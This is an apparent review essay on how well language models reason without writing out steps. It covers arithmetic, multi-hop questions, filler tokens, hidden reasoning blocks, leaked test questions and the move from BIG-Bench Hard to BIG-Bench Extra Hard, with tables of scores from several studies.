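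How well models do arithmetic without writing steps depends on the operation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes tests of recent models with and without long reasoning. Without it, they excelled at addition and averages, but none scored above 60% on multiplication, division, powers or standard deviations, even with credit for close answers. With long reasoning they improved, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Multistep arithmetic in BBH uses small numbers, but it nests multiplication inside other operations, so a model has to multiply, which these models do badly in one pass, and also keep track of intermediate results.

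### Questions with several hops

Researchers have studied reasoning without written steps mostly through multi-hop questions, in which each step needs the result of the one before. For example, answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires recalling that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Web of lies and shuffled objects also have steps that depend on each other this way, but multi-hop questions usually require factual knowledge as well.

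In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), a model answered questions about a text, either directly or after writing steps. The scores measure overlap with the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Hops | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Scores for direct answers fall by two thirds when questions go from one hop to two. On two-hop questions, they also fall with the length of the text, from 0.57 at about 500 tokens to 0.23 at about 4,000, so part of the failure comes from having to find the facts in a long text.

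*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler test. The model has to follow a link to one of three people and then give that person's birth year, which appears in the input. Guessing scores 33.3%. Nearly all the models trained for the study scored within 5 points of that, even without background text. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. A plot of these scores would look much like the flat and emergent curves of 2022.

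The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports results for much stronger models. Its questions chain together facts such as atomic numbers, ages at death, Nobel prizes and the order in which US states joined the union. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. The table shows results for two later models, first with the question alone and then with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after it as filler.

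| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The rise in performance from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro shows that developers can improve this kind of reasoning without letting the model write out steps. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao set up a public forecast on whether, by 2026, a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly 128 times out of 128.

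The effect of filler is surprising because the dots that Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write in 2022 made almost no difference. Like the dots, filler adds parallel computation but no serial depth. Gemini 3 Pro therefore had enough layers for the three-hop questions it solved only with filler. It failed on them without filler for another reason, perhaps because it recalled the facts too unreliably, and more parallel computation was enough to help.

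None of the models in the blog post did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Scores fell more sharply as hops were added than unreliable recall alone would predict. If each hop succeeded independently with probability *p*, Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two hops would give *p* = √0.60 ≈ 0.77. The expected scores would then be about 46% on three hops and 36% on four, but it got 34% on three and close to nothing on four. This pattern would appear if the network were running out of layers, or if the later hops involved harder facts, as they do in some of these questions.

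The tester also ran an experiment that required multiple hops but no recall. Claude Opus 4.5 was given a table for each hop, listing every possible value, so it only had to look up one entry after another. With the problem and the tables repeated in the prompt, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, the same model had done worse than Claude Opus 4. A model can therefore reliably do three dependent lookups in one pass when the facts are in the prompt, as they are in web of lies and shuffled objects. BBH's chains are a little longer, and the post has no results for them, but this experiment makes it likely that some transformers can follow a five-person chain in one pass.

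Repeating the problem may work for the same reason that U-PaLM did well on navigate. A model that can attend only to earlier text can use the whole first copy as it processes the second.

Whether a model can combine facts without writing steps also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking them questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. Both kinds of question have two hops, so having too few layers can't by itself explain the failures.

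Some evidence still suggests that dependent steps are harder than independent ones. The blog post also reports a test in which models had to recall several numbers and add them up, which lets the network recall the numbers in parallel. Models did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of facts, though the gap was smaller than the tester had expected.

### Hidden reasoning and leaked questions

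In 2022, a tester could see every token that PaLM wrote. Many current models reason in a separate block of text before the visible answer, and the company that runs the model may hide that text or not let users turn the reasoning off. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that disables reasoning. To try to prevent it, the tester behind the blog post wrote the start of the model's answer and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. The model may sometimes have reasoned without the service returning the text, which would make its scores too high, but the chance of this is small. The unusual format could also have made the scores too low.

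Turning reasoning off may not stop a model from writing out steps either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that "keep thinking when told not to" and tests whether the text before an answer is empty, whether it is relevant to the question and whether it contains explicit inference. Without such a check, an answer-only score is little evidence that a model can do a task without writing steps, because a few written intermediate results may be enough to solve a short BBH question.

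Reasoning settings differ between companies, which also complicates comparisons. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used each provider's lightest setting. Anthropic's was a cap on tokens, OpenAI's and Google's were levels of effort, and Together AI's was a switch. The number of reasoning tokens per question differed greatly between them. It is safer to compare a model with itself, as *SyntaxBench* (2026) does on character-manipulation tasks. Gemma 4, an open 31-billion-parameter Google model, scored almost the same with reasoning on or off on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one example. The largest PaLM, an older model, could hardly ever join the last letters of two words without writing steps, so some character tasks may no longer need them.

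Leaked test questions can also raise answer-only scores, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to work it out. Kurtulush raises this problem for ARC-Challenge. No system clearly beat guessing on that test in 2018, but the three models in his study scored 82% to 95% without written steps, and adding steps raised scores by only 1.4 points on average. The questions may be easy for these models, or they may have been in the training data, and the same uncertainty applies to BBH.

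A model can also skip the middle step of a multi-hop question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If training texts often mention Johansson together with the United States, the model can answer without knowing the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The blog post avoids most such shortcuts by combining facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as by asking for the Nobel laureate in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium.

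Hidden reasoning and leaks both inflate answer-only scores, so a high score from a recent model needs more checking than a low one. Neither problem can explain the near-chance scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on web of lies, although a better prompt might raise them.

### From BIG-Bench Hard to BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on BBH, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. The models could write out steps, so these scores don't show how many of the tasks they could do without doing so. Researchers replaced BBH with BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which has harder tasks. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), each BBEH task has 200 problems, except one with 120.

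At its release in 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on BBEH and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means, which a few low scores can pull down a long way. For scores *x*₁ to *x*₂₃, the harmonic mean is

23 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₂₃),

with a small adjustment so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. A model with 90% on one task and 2% on another has a plain average of 46% but a harmonic mean of about 4%. By plain average, the two best models on BBEH scored 23.9% and 54.2%. The reasoning model's lead is more than fourfold on the harmonic mean and a little over twofold on the plain average, so the choice of average decides how dramatic it looks.

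BBEH scores have risen since. Google DeepMind lists results for the Gemma 4 models of 2026, which have a reasoning mode, and for the older Gemma 3, which does not. These results are probably plain averages, because Gemma 3's 19.3% would otherwise be about twice the best general-purpose score at the benchmark's release.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no reasoning mode | 27 billion | – | 19.3% |
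| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 35 | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 42 | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 48 | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 25 billion, 3.8 billion active per token | 30 | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 60 | 74.4% |

The parameter counts leave out the large lookup tables in the two smallest models. The Gemma 4 scores rise steeply with size, and Gemma 3 scores far below the Gemma 4 model closest to it in size. This looks like the 2022 BBH result, with a low score for a model that doesn't reason and a steep curve for models that do. The 26-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 12-billion one but scores higher, as we would expect if written reasoning can make up for a shallower network.

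But the comparison differs from the 2022 PaLM experiment, in which the same trained model received both prompts. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 had different training, and Gemma 4 also does better on tests where written steps usually add little. On MMMLU, a multilingual test of school and university subjects, the score rose from 70.7% for Gemma 3 to 88.4% for the largest Gemma 4. Better training in general probably accounts for part of the 55-point gap on BBEH. The smallest Gemma 4, with less than a tenth of Gemma 3's parameters, did slightly worse than Gemma 3 on MMMLU, at 67.4%, but slightly better on BBEH, which hints at what reasoning adds.

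Answering without written steps also doesn't explain the low scores on BBEH. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports a score of 7.9% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is not a reasoning model, although half of its responses were longer than 2,076 characters, far longer than a bare answer. The scoring program found no answer to mark in 42.9% of cases, but excluding those cases raises accuracy to only about 14%. So the gap in scores at the benchmark's release was probably between models that write ordinary steps and models trained to reason at length.

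When problems are hard enough, written steps no longer guarantee a steep improvement, and small models' results on BBEH can look flat even after training in reasoning. *ReSyn* (2026) compares models of around 7 billion parameters with a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each task. The standard instruction-following model scored below this baseline. Training on computer-generated reasoning problems raised the score by about 27% in relative terms, but only to 14.29%.

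A closer repeat of the 2022 experiment would run all five sizes of Gemma 4 on BBEH with reasoning mode on and off, and check that the models wrote nothing before their answers when it was off. The software can turn reasoning mode on or off, but Google DeepMind's table gives only one BBEH score per model.
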